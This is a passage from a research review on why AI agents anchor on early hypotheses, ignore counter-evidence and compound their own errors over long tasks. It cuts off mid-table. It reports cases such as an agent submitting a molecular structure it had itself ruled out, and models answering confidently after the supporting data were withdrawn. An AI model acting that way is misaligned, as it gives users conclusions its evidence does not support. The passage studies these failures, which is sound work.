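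Xiao and Yu also had each agent state its own hypothesis in one sentence before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, depending on the model. Only the 9.5-point gain, in GLM-5, was statistically significant, so the experiment did not detect any harm from self-generated hypotheses.

These results do not show that agents readily give up their own hypotheses. The names are invented, so an agent that has not yet searched has almost no way to come up with Maren Corvane. Its first guess would usually be vague or name somebody who appears in none of the documents, and a keyword search would then find little to support it. The shop agent's "stale cache" hypothesis is different, because the bug report made it plausible and there are real cache logs to find. A fair comparison would put the same wrong name in the user's message in one condition and in the agent's own earlier turn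 in the other, as the experiments on a model's own answers and errors did with simpler material.

### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

If an agent fails because it looks at only one side, telling it to look at the other should help. Xiao and Yu kept the user's wrong suggestion and added one of two instructions to the system prompt. They told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The figures are percentage-point changes relative to no instruction.

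| Model | Seek evidence against: opened | Seek evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

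Sol and Luna became more accurate because the instruction to search against their hypothesis led them to evidence they had lacked. Their accuracy rose by about as much as their rate of opening that evidence. Reading both sides helped them less, probably because an agent can do this only for candidates it has already seen, and Luna often never saw Vantiel's name.

The table doesn't support a simple rule for choosing an instruction based on the stage at which an agent fails. Telling Qwen3-Next to "read both sides" hardly changed anything, even though its main fault was leaving documents unopened. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening almost no additional counter-evidence, so it must have made different use of what it read. That gain is larger than the 21 points it had lost to the wrong suggestion. Some of the gain may come from the roughly one-fifth of runs in which GLM-5 had declined to choose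 an answer, with or without the suggestion.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate under both instructions. Xiao and Yu do not establish why. This is probably partly because MiniMax's errors came from misjudging documents, so opening more of them did not help. But this explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a loss of 10 points.

The loss may have to do with the wording of the instruction, which tells the agent to search for evidence against whatever hypothesis is leading at the time. If the agent has read the first-hand records and now favours Vantiel, the right answer, it will look for evidence against Vantiel, and these worlds always contain three documents that supply it. A model that weighs sources well will keep the right answer, but one that tends to follow the last thing it read may not. Testing this would require recording which name the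 agent favoured just before each additional search. Adding "Wait" after an answer carries the same risk of leading a model away from a right answer.

All of these runs included a wrong suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the instructions would affect an agent whose user was right. That matters to anyone who wants to keep such an instruction in a system prompt permanently.

### The order of search results

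An early hypothesis may also come from the first document that a search returns. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions such as who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The two conditions differed only in which of the two relevant documents was listed first. The agent had three tool calls, including the search. In a comparison without search, the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full, beginning with either a document that supported the right answer or one that supported the wrong answer.

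| Model | Rise in wrong answers with the wrong document first (points) | Same, with all evidence supplied | Runs with no choice made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
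| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

(The last column refers to the search condition. Missing responses leave even the direction of Fable 5's effect uncertain.)

The order of the documents strongly affected the agents' answers when they had to search, but hardly affected them when they were given all the documents at once. The two conditions also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't show that searching itself makes agents prone to anchoring. The full set contains three documents for the right person and two for the wrong one, while the first page of search results contains one of each. When the evidence is tied and only two calls are left, an agent has some reason, though a weak one, to trust the higher-ranked result. A more careful agent would report that the sources conflict. GLM-5 did so in 89% of runs, which is one reason order affected it so little.

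The models also failed at different points than they had with the user's suggestion, when GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to find the evidence and Opus 5 had not failed at all. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 left the right one unopened in 142 of 200 runs and gave the wrong name in 43% of those. It never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it opened the right document. Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. Where an agent goes wrong therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a diagnosis from one experiment may not apply to another.

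These runs were too short to show whether the first result changes what an agent looks for later. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied longer searches with a public research agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 disputed questions. They ran the agent in pairs with the same documents and the same first query. Documents supporting the claim ranked first in one run of each pair, and documents opposing it ranked first in the other. By the fourth round of searching, the two runs had issued different queries in 63.9% of pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75.0%.

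The ranking directly affected which documents the agent was likely to select, so the second figure doesn't show that earlier reading redirected the search. The difference in later queries is better evidence, since both runs began with the same query. Pairs of runs with identical rankings would show how many pairs would have diverged anyway. The runs also ended up with different evidence. On a scale from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour), the average position of the first two documents differed by 0.58 between the two rankings.

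Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction for this. Suppose that there are two documents, scored +1 and −1, and that an agent opens just one of them, choosing the first with a probability of 80%. The average score of what it reads is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, although the documents balance out. Dividing each score by twice its probability of selection gives +0.625 for the first and −2.5 for the second, and the expected value is then:

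0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0

Single runs can be far off, as the −2.5 shows, so the full method combines this correction with a prediction of each document's score made before the search. On the public agent, the full method reduced the error by 60% compared with averaging the documents read, though the predictions alone reduced it by 58%. The method needs a known set of documents and a record of the selection probabilities, so it is better suited to auditing a search than to everyday use. It also doesn't change the agent's own conclusion.

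### Dead ends and whose work they were

A wrong hypothesis can leave behind a record of fruitless work. People in that position often carry on, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy and organisational researchers call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) recounts that studies since the 1970s have found that people responsible for a failing investment tend to persist with it, and that one explanation is that they feel accountable for the original choice.

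Xiao and Yu gave agents such a record. In one question, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. The correct chain of documents leads through a delegation to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain leads from the organising committee to somebody else and ends at an unconnected firm. Before the agent began, its context contained ten searches along this second chain, with real results from the search tool, presented as the agent's own. Xiao and Yu then asked it, in a final message, to continue from where it had left off, and gave it 12 tool calls of its own.

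A history's length alone might make an agent worse, so the researchers built a neutral history with the same number of steps and nearly the same length, made of searches on unrelated documents. They counted a run as switching to the productive route if at least one later search returned mostly documents from that route.

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, in 87% after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end. The total drop of 76.5 points thus divides into 13 points for having a history at all and 63.5 points for what was in it. Two dead-end steps were enough for a large drop. Seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. (Fable 5 did not take part, because its safety layer rejects invented tool histories.)

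The drop looks like a bias, because ten steps without an answer should make an agent more willing to try another route. But part of Qwen3-Next's persistence may come from obeying the request to continue from where it had left off. An agent that takes this request literally after the dead-end history will search further along the same chain, while the neutral history contains no such chain. The chain also ends at a real organisation within its world, which an agent could mistake for the answer.

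If agents persisted for the reason that people are thought to, they should switch less after their own work than after somebody else's. Xiao and Yu rewrote the same searches as a list of notes placed before the question, and described them either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in switching in any of the ten models, and for eight of them the data rule out a difference of more than five points. Qwen3-Next was estimated to switch 8 points less after somebody else's work, the opposite of the predicted direction, though this could be chance.

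The null result counts against an explanation based on responsibility, at least for lists of searches. It seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma stopped favouring an earlier answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. But Gemma was given an answer, which a model can be committed to, while the search agents were given a list of steps that had not produced one. Both versions of the notes also appeared in the user's message, so the test changed only how the notes were described, not their conversational role, which mattered in Tsui's experiments. Finally, most models switched in more than four out of five runs even after the full dead-end history, which may have left little room for a difference to appear.

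Invented histories may also poorly predict what an agent does after its own mistakes. In an exploratory version, the agents did all the searching themselves, and the tool rigged the first five result pages in favour of the dead end. Qwen3-Next ended 175 of its 200 runs before it reached a search that was not rigged. It switched away from the dead end in 24 of the other 25. Those 25 runs may be unusual, but the results suggest that when Qwen3-Next did the searching itself, it was more likely to stop too soon than to keep pursuing the dead end.

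## Laboratory agents that gather evidence and do not use it

In Xiao and Yu's search worlds, each document named its candidate in a sentence or two. Laboratory results usually need interpretation before their bearing on a hypothesis is clear, so an agent has more chances to leave them unused. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tools in eight domains and examined what the agents did with the results.

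The study covers more than 25,000 runs across eight domains and tests GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In four domains, such as simulating materials or operating an atomic force microscope, the method is known and the agent has to carry it out. In three others, the agent has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a compound, falls between these two types. On the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks, even the best agent scored below 60%.

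### Turning a trace into a graph

To see how the agents reached their answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate 626 traces, all from ReAct agents, which write out their reasoning. It first labelled parts of each trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement about evidence, or a commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows between the labelled parts, with a supporting quotation for each. For the shop agent, a complete graph would look like this:

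stale cache (hypothesis) → inspect the cached copy (test) → old price, saved forty seconds ago (evidence) → the copy is fresh (judgement) → the price job failed (revised hypothesis)

If the agent never mentioned the timestamp again, the chain would end at the evidence. The researchers defined good and bad habits as patterns in these graphs and counted how many traces contained each pattern.

| Shape in the graph | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
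| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that the agent never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis without a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis revised in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The paper's appendix also gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which don't fit the overall 26%. The rates in the table do.)

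These figures are the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that went unused. If each result had an independent 5% chance of going unused, a trace with twenty results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. Claude made more tool calls than the other models, which may partly explain why its traces contained unused evidence more often.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Only 29% of traces contained any revision, so agents that revised a hypothesis nearly always did so in response to evidence. One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the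 evidence against it is clear. That is too strong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which revised a hypothesis after refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%.

### A structure rejected and then submitted

One of those unresolved contradictions comes from a task in which Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. A proton NMR spectrum shows a signal for each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms, and the size of the signal gives the number of atoms in the group. Claude hypothesized that the molecule was an isopropyl ester, whose isopropyl group contains two equivalent methyl groups with three hydrogens each.

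Claude tested this by simulating the ester's spectrum. The simulation gave a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 on the spectrum's scale, while the measured spectrum had a signal for only three, at 1.43. Claude concluded from this difference, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it wrote that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

The excuse is poor because the number of hydrogens follows from the structure itself, even though a simulation may misplace a signal. Claude also listed a four-line signal as key evidence for its answer. A hydrogen with three neighbouring hydrogens produces four lines, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and produces seven, so this signal was also evidence against the ester.

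Claude found the counter-evidence and at first interpreted it correctly, but then failed to act on it. It may have kept its hypothesis because of pressure to stay consistent with its earlier reasoning, or because the task required an answer and it had not proposed another structure.

### Missing arrows

Unused evidence and unrevised beliefs are both defined by arrows that are absent from the graph, so anything that makes the annotating model miss an arrow raises the reported rates. The annotation rules make this likely in several ways:

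- Every tool output counts as evidence, including routine messages that need no response.
- No arrow can run directly from evidence to the next test. If an agent silently uses a result to choose its next step, the result looks unused.
- The annotating model saw 20 messages at a time and had instructions to leave out an arrow when in doubt.

Experts agreed with 95.7% of the annotations in a sample of 25 traces. But they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows the model produced, so this figure would not measure how many the model missed. The experts also agreed with one another little better than chance about which annotations were wrong.

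In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mistook a directory called SW for a file. Ríos-García and colleagues say that it never revised this belief, but their excerpt shows it later running a simulation with Si.sw, a file inside that directory. It had evidently corrected the mistake without announcing a new hypothesis. Some of the 71% may therefore be traces with similar unstated corrections.

Even if its graphs are accurate, the study cannot show that an early hypothesis caused agents to neglect evidence, because it has no condition in which agents start without a hypothesis or with a different one. The pattern across domains also gives little support to that explanation. Unused evidence appeared in 82% of traces on routine workflows and in 60% on tasks where the agent had to find something hidden. If attachment to a hypothesis were the main cause, we would expect the higher rate on the tasks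 with something hidden, although routine tool outputs probably inflate the 82% figure.

Weak reasoning or missing knowledge, rather than an early hypothesis, could also explain why agents leave evidence unused. An agent that can't interpret a spectrum won't use it, whatever it believes, and two of the three models largely lacked the knowledge needed for the molecule task. In the researchers' statistical model of success, reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, while the choice between two versions of the agent loop accounted for 1.5%. A more direct test for bias would check whether agents use results that contradict their current hypothesis less often than equally clear results that support it.

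The models are also old for a claim about current agents, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. The closest thing to a replication on a newer model is a small comparison with GPT-5.5, described below, which classifies the agents' steps in a similar way.

### Starting from another run

Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents with part of an earlier run in their context. They chose tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of trials and inserted either the first one or two steps of the earlier run or all but the last one or two. The software reran the tool calls so that their results matched the current state of the experiment, and the agent continued as if it had taken the steps itself.

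On the molecule and ion tasks, agents given the first steps of a successful run did little or no better than agents starting fresh. Their success rate rose sharply only when they received nearly the whole run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, it fell to 12% or less. On a machine-learning task with a known method, the success rate stayed at 40% or more even with failed steps in the context.

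The researchers conclude that wrong reasoning "strongly anchors the agent". Their experiment shows that agents seldom recover from a nearly complete failed run, but such a run contains badly chosen tests and uninformative results as well as a wrong hypothesis. Okcu and colleagues' transplanted reasoning similarly included false facts about the grid. In the ion task, the repeated tool calls also use up a limited sample, so the agent may no longer be able to run the test it needs. Keeping the failed run's results but deleting its stated hypotheses would separate these explanations. The collapse also came from late steps, when the text may already have contained the wrong conclusion, so it is weak evidence about the effect of an initial guess.

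### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

An agent can also neglect evidence because it already knows the answer. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with newer models and 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data. Such data record how active each gene is in individual cells. They edited the data behind each question in three ways: shuffling it without affecting the answer, removing the evidence for the answer, or reversing the evidence so that it favoured another option. They checked each edit by recalculating the statistic that determines the answer.

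One question asks which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and the correct answer is PECAM1. In the withdrawn version, the researchers deleted that gene from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

| Model | Score without data | Score with original data | Score after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Score after reversal |
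| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 85% | 98% | 85% | 59% | 33% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 100% | 89% | 52% | 41% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 87% | 56% | 72% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 100% | 81% | 65% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 94% | 78% | 63% | 31% |

(All scores use the original answer key, even where the edited data no longer support it.)

After the withdrawal, the three Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit on average. Every model except Haiku 4.5 then scored within two points of its score with no data. The simplest explanation is that the models answered from prior knowledge and by ruling out the other options, as they would have without opening a file.

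The format of the questions made this worse. In 35% of the withdrawn runs, the Claude models reported that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the models chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs and never with the original data, and the credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. In many runs, then, the agents had recognised that the data were insufficient, but the original format gave them no way to answer that.

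Reversed evidence is a harder test because the data now support a different option. The Claude models chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. In one question, the researchers moved the measurements of RHO, a gene active in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 correctly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods.

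Suppose that an agent's knowledge gives odds of 99 to 1 for rods. Suppose also that it would see such data 2% of the time if rods were right, because of labelling errors, and 90% of the time if cones were right. The new odds are:

99 × 0.02/0.90 = 2.2, a probability of 69% for rods

An agent with no prior knowledge, starting from even odds, should put the probability of rods at about 2% after seeing the same data. But this defence doesn't apply to most cases. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, doing so in 67% of runs.

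To test the role of prior knowledge, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten questions. The Claude models' score without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their score with the original data hardly changed (94% and 91%). The models followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data well enough, but in many of the earlier runs they had given more weight to what they knew about the genes.

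That knowledge is different from an early hypothesis in the context. Each version of the data went to a new agent, so no agent had an earlier answer to defend. An agent may have formed a first impression from the question, as the models in Dang and colleagues' experiments did, but the experiment didn't measure this. To test whether agents stick to an earlier answer, an experimenter could have an agent answer from the original data, give it the reversed data in the same context, and compare its new answer with that of an agent that had seen only the reversed data. Using coded gene names would make prior knowledge interfere much less.

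### Recording a belief for each hypothesis

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the laboratory study, argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that published research rarely records failures, so models learn little from it about when to abandon a hypothesis. Their proposed remedies include a lasting record of beliefs that an agent can revise during an investigation.

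Takahara and Mizoguchi's *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that records each hypothesis in its own entry, with a probability that the agent states when it proposes the hypothesis. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence and, for calculations and analyses, certifying that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

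They tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three problems in materials science. The agent had to find out which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours in a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. It proposed between 10 and 20 hypotheses per problem. Its confidence in one hypothesis, about the size of atoms, rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. Its confidence in a textbook explanation for the same compounds fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a revised version of that explanation fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

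Without the protocol, an agent that planned its work in advance spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison used three runs of each agent on one problem. Part of the difference comes from how belief updates were counted. Attaching evidence counted as an update whenever it changed a recorded probability, and the planning agent kept no record of probabilities. It may have changed its mind without stating a belief. The comparison also doesn't show whether the protocol led to better conclusions.

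Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its evidence. In one of three runs with the older model GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. Later systems require more detail. In *EvoSCM* (2026), each hypothesis is a causal model whose predictions the agent can test. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the agent labels how each observation bears on each hypothesis before updating its beliefs.

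Every hypothesis to which GPT-5.5 gave a starting belief above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high starting beliefs only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. The way the agent formed these hypotheses favours the first explanation. Entirely new hypotheses started at 0.35 on average, while those that merged earlier hypotheses started at 0.81, and the protocol let the agent merge hypotheses only after it had tested or judged them. Most of the confident hypotheses were therefore probably not early guesses, and the experiment can't show what the agent would have done with a confident first guess that was wrong.

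The agent's starting beliefs may still have been too low, given how it later judged the evidence. If ten independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11%. A larger set of such records could be used to calculate a Martingale Score from the agent's own stated probabilities, without another model rating its reasoning. But the agent also decides which results to trust, so it could dismiss a result that contradicted its hypothesis before that result affected any recorded belief.

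## Errors that accumulate over long tasks and conversations

When Ríos-García and colleagues put nearly all of a failed run into an agent's context, the agent seldom recovered. Long tasks produce such contexts without any help from an experimenter, because an agent makes occasional mistakes and then reads them at every later step. Suppose each step is right with a fixed probability p and the agent never corrects itself. The chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ, which reaches one half at:

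n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If an agent gets each step right with a constant probability p = 0.99, its chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is about 50%. Long tasks would therefore often fail even if earlier mistakes had no influence on later ones. To demonstrate an influence, an experimenter has to show that p falls as mistakes build up in the context.

### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors accumulate in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. Five of the seven models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, were almost always right in the first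 turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

The researchers also measured turn accuracy, which counts only whether the model made the latest addition correctly. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as correct. Turn accuracy therefore doesn't count an earlier mistake again, but it still fell as the task went on.

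That fall in accuracy could come from the errors in the history or from its length. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, set the share of wrong totals among them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories all have the same number of turns, so length can't explain differences in accuracy between them. A history with no errors shows the effect of length alone.

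Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. This further drop is called self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's own earlier turns raise its error rate.

Larger models overcame the decline in accuracy over longer tasks, but not the self-conditioning. After an error-free history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing a text consistently with its earlier content, which makes them less accurate when that content is a series of wrong sums.

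Agents in real use can also carry a wrong value forward, which turn accuracy does not measure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated this error by having Qwen3-8B number the records in a long ledger. Around step 100, Serval raised the number in the model's last reply by 10. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 returned to the right number within two steps. The model had been told to continue counting from its last reply, which can explain why the error persisted without assuming that the model was attached to a belief.

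### What reasoning changed

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to match the text that came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may start fresh on each turn. In the traces the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. A model doesn't need those totals in this task, because the dictionary and all the words named so far remain in its context.

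However, the definition of turn accuracy does not fit this explanation well, because a model that ignored a wrong total and worked out the right one would not have made the expected addition. Either the models used their last total more than the traces suggest, or the scoring also accepted a correct total.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that training explains the difference. But the researchers could not separately test the effect of deleting old reasoning in those models, because the models stopped reasoning once it was deleted. Telling models to recheck their previous total in each turn had mixed results. Gemma 3 improved at first, but it filled its context window sooner and its performance collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

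To see whether agents have the same problem, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks, looking for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48% of failures on household tasks in a text world, 33% on a shopping site and 20% on general research questions resembled self-conditioning. These percentages are a rough guide, because an agent may also repeat a failed action when it has no better idea.

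### The same wrong answer several times

The wrong totals in the running sum change from turn to turn, so the model has no single wrong answer to keep. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that do contain a single wrong answer. In one version, the user asks for a solution and adds a wrong answer that they think is correct. In the other, the assistant has already given the wrong answer in one or more earlier turns, and the user repeats the question without comment.

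GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 43 problems about shapes. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user and 37% after wrong answers from the assistant. On programming problems, it fell by 45% and 36%, respectively. Three small open models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong earlier answer and by 24% to 62% after five.

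When the models answered wrongly, they mostly repeated the planted answer. After five planted turns, it made up 65% to 94% of seven open models' wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. It would have made up 33% if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The researchers had picked the planted answer at random, so it often wasn't a mistake the model was likely to make on its own.

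Earlier answers, even correct ones, can narrow the range of later attempts. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 distinct programs in 50 attempts at one problem, but only one distinct program after five turns that contained a working solution. GPT-4.1 did not show this effect on the same problem, going from 35 distinct programs to 40. These counts treat any change in the text as a different program.

On controversial claims, the opposite view influenced the models more when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from the user. They reversed their usual position in 28% of attempts in the first case and 18% in the second, compared with less than 5% when the view appeared in neither place.

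Nam and colleagues tested whether planted errors affected models less on questions they usually answered correctly. They measured accuracy over 50 attempts, which is related to confidence but not the same. Accuracy before the planted errors was only weakly correlated with accuracy after them, and the correlation generally weakened as the errors were repeated. This suggests that being able to solve a problem reliably gave a model little protection, although the correlation would also be low if the errors had pushed accuracy close to zero on nearly every question. In Temkit's study of earlier verdicts, certainty did give some protection.

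Training can reduce the effect of earlier mistakes on later answers. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the questions they used for reinforcement learning. With three earlier mistakes in its context, Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 55% of a set of school science questions before training, 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 88% after training with planted wrong answers. Qwen3-4B, which started at 95%, did not improve.

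Some of this improvement might come from a shortcut. On the graduate-level questions, the same Gemma model's accuracy rose from 4% to 34%. A model that had learned only to avoid the answer in its context and guess among the other three would get 33%. Putting correct answers in the context would show whether the trained model rejects those too. The training also gave limited gains when models had to improve on their own failed attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that a model may have failed those questions because it can't solve them, in which case ignoring its earlier answer is not enough.

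### Answers before the question is complete

In ordinary conversations, a wrong early answer often comes from missing information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

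"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten simulated conversations for each. Scores were 39% lower on average when the user revealed the instruction gradually than when the model received it all at once. (The paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be 28%.) Models kept 95% of their original score when a single message listed all the pieces, so the rewording of the instruction explains little of the loss. Most of it came from inconsistency, as the scores of the best runs fell by 16% while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled.

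Models that attempted a full answer early did worse. In programming and mathematics, the average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, 52 when it came in the middle fifth and 64 when it came in the last. Laban and Hayashi suggest that early attempts contain wrong assumptions that later conflict with what the user says. Later attempts also grew longer than answers to the complete instruction, which would fit with models patching their old answers instead of starting again.

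The comparison exaggerates the effect if the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place. A simulated conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct first attempt would also be the last turn and fall into the last fifth. This early ending can't explain the rise between the earlier groups, but harder instructions might.

Reasoning helped with the running sum, but here the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Reasoning can't supply a detail that the user hasn't mentioned yet, and a premature answer stays in the conversation even if the software deletes the reasoning behind it. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions.

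Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. This could explain why a model answers an incomplete request, but it explains less well why the model sticks to that answer after the user supplies the missing details.

### Three causes that look alike

These experiments can all produce the same curve, in which a model does worse as a conversation goes on. At least three causes could be behind it:

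- **Loyalty to a hypothesis.** A particular answer becomes more likely to recur once it is in the context. The shop agent keeps returning to the stale cache.
- **Imitation of an error-prone style.** A history full of mistakes makes new and different mistakes more likely. The shop agent misreads one log and then misreads another.
- **Difficulty with long text.** The model loses track of relevant information whether or not the earlier text contains errors.

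The errors help distinguish these explanations. The models Nam and colleagues tested mostly repeated the planted answer, which fits loyalty to it, but induction heads that copy matching text would produce the same result. The running-sum task isolates imitation because the error-free history controls for length and turn accuracy excludes errors carried over from earlier totals.

Conversation length can't explain most of the performance loss that Laban and Hayashi found. With two models, the loss appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction into two messages. It did not appear in a translation task where each message added two sentences to a growing document, so new information never required changing earlier work.

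Irrelevant text can cause errors even when the agent has made none before. Serval put a block of unrelated prose and codes before each message in the ledger task. The counter then failed in all 20 runs, but in none without the block, although the block made the prompt at step 100 only about 14% longer. The model's handling of the current record showed no clear change. Such an agent might seem to be sticking to an earlier number when the added text had caused it to miscount.

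The causes also predict different results from different remedies.

| Cause | New conversation with the facts restated | Summary of earlier replies | Failed attempts replaced by filler of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to a hypothesis | Helps if the restatement omits the hypothesis | Helps only if the summary omits it | Helps |
| Imitation of errors | Helps | Helps if the summary is accurate | Helps |
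| Difficulty with long text | Helps if the restatement is shorter | Helps | Does not help |

Whichever of these causes applies, deleting a failed attempt may remove a useful record. Without it, the shop agent could read the same bug report, suspect the cache again and repeat the same test.

### What clearing the context achieved

Laban and Hayashi compared a fresh start with a restatement inside the old conversation. These are average scores on four of their tasks.

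| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
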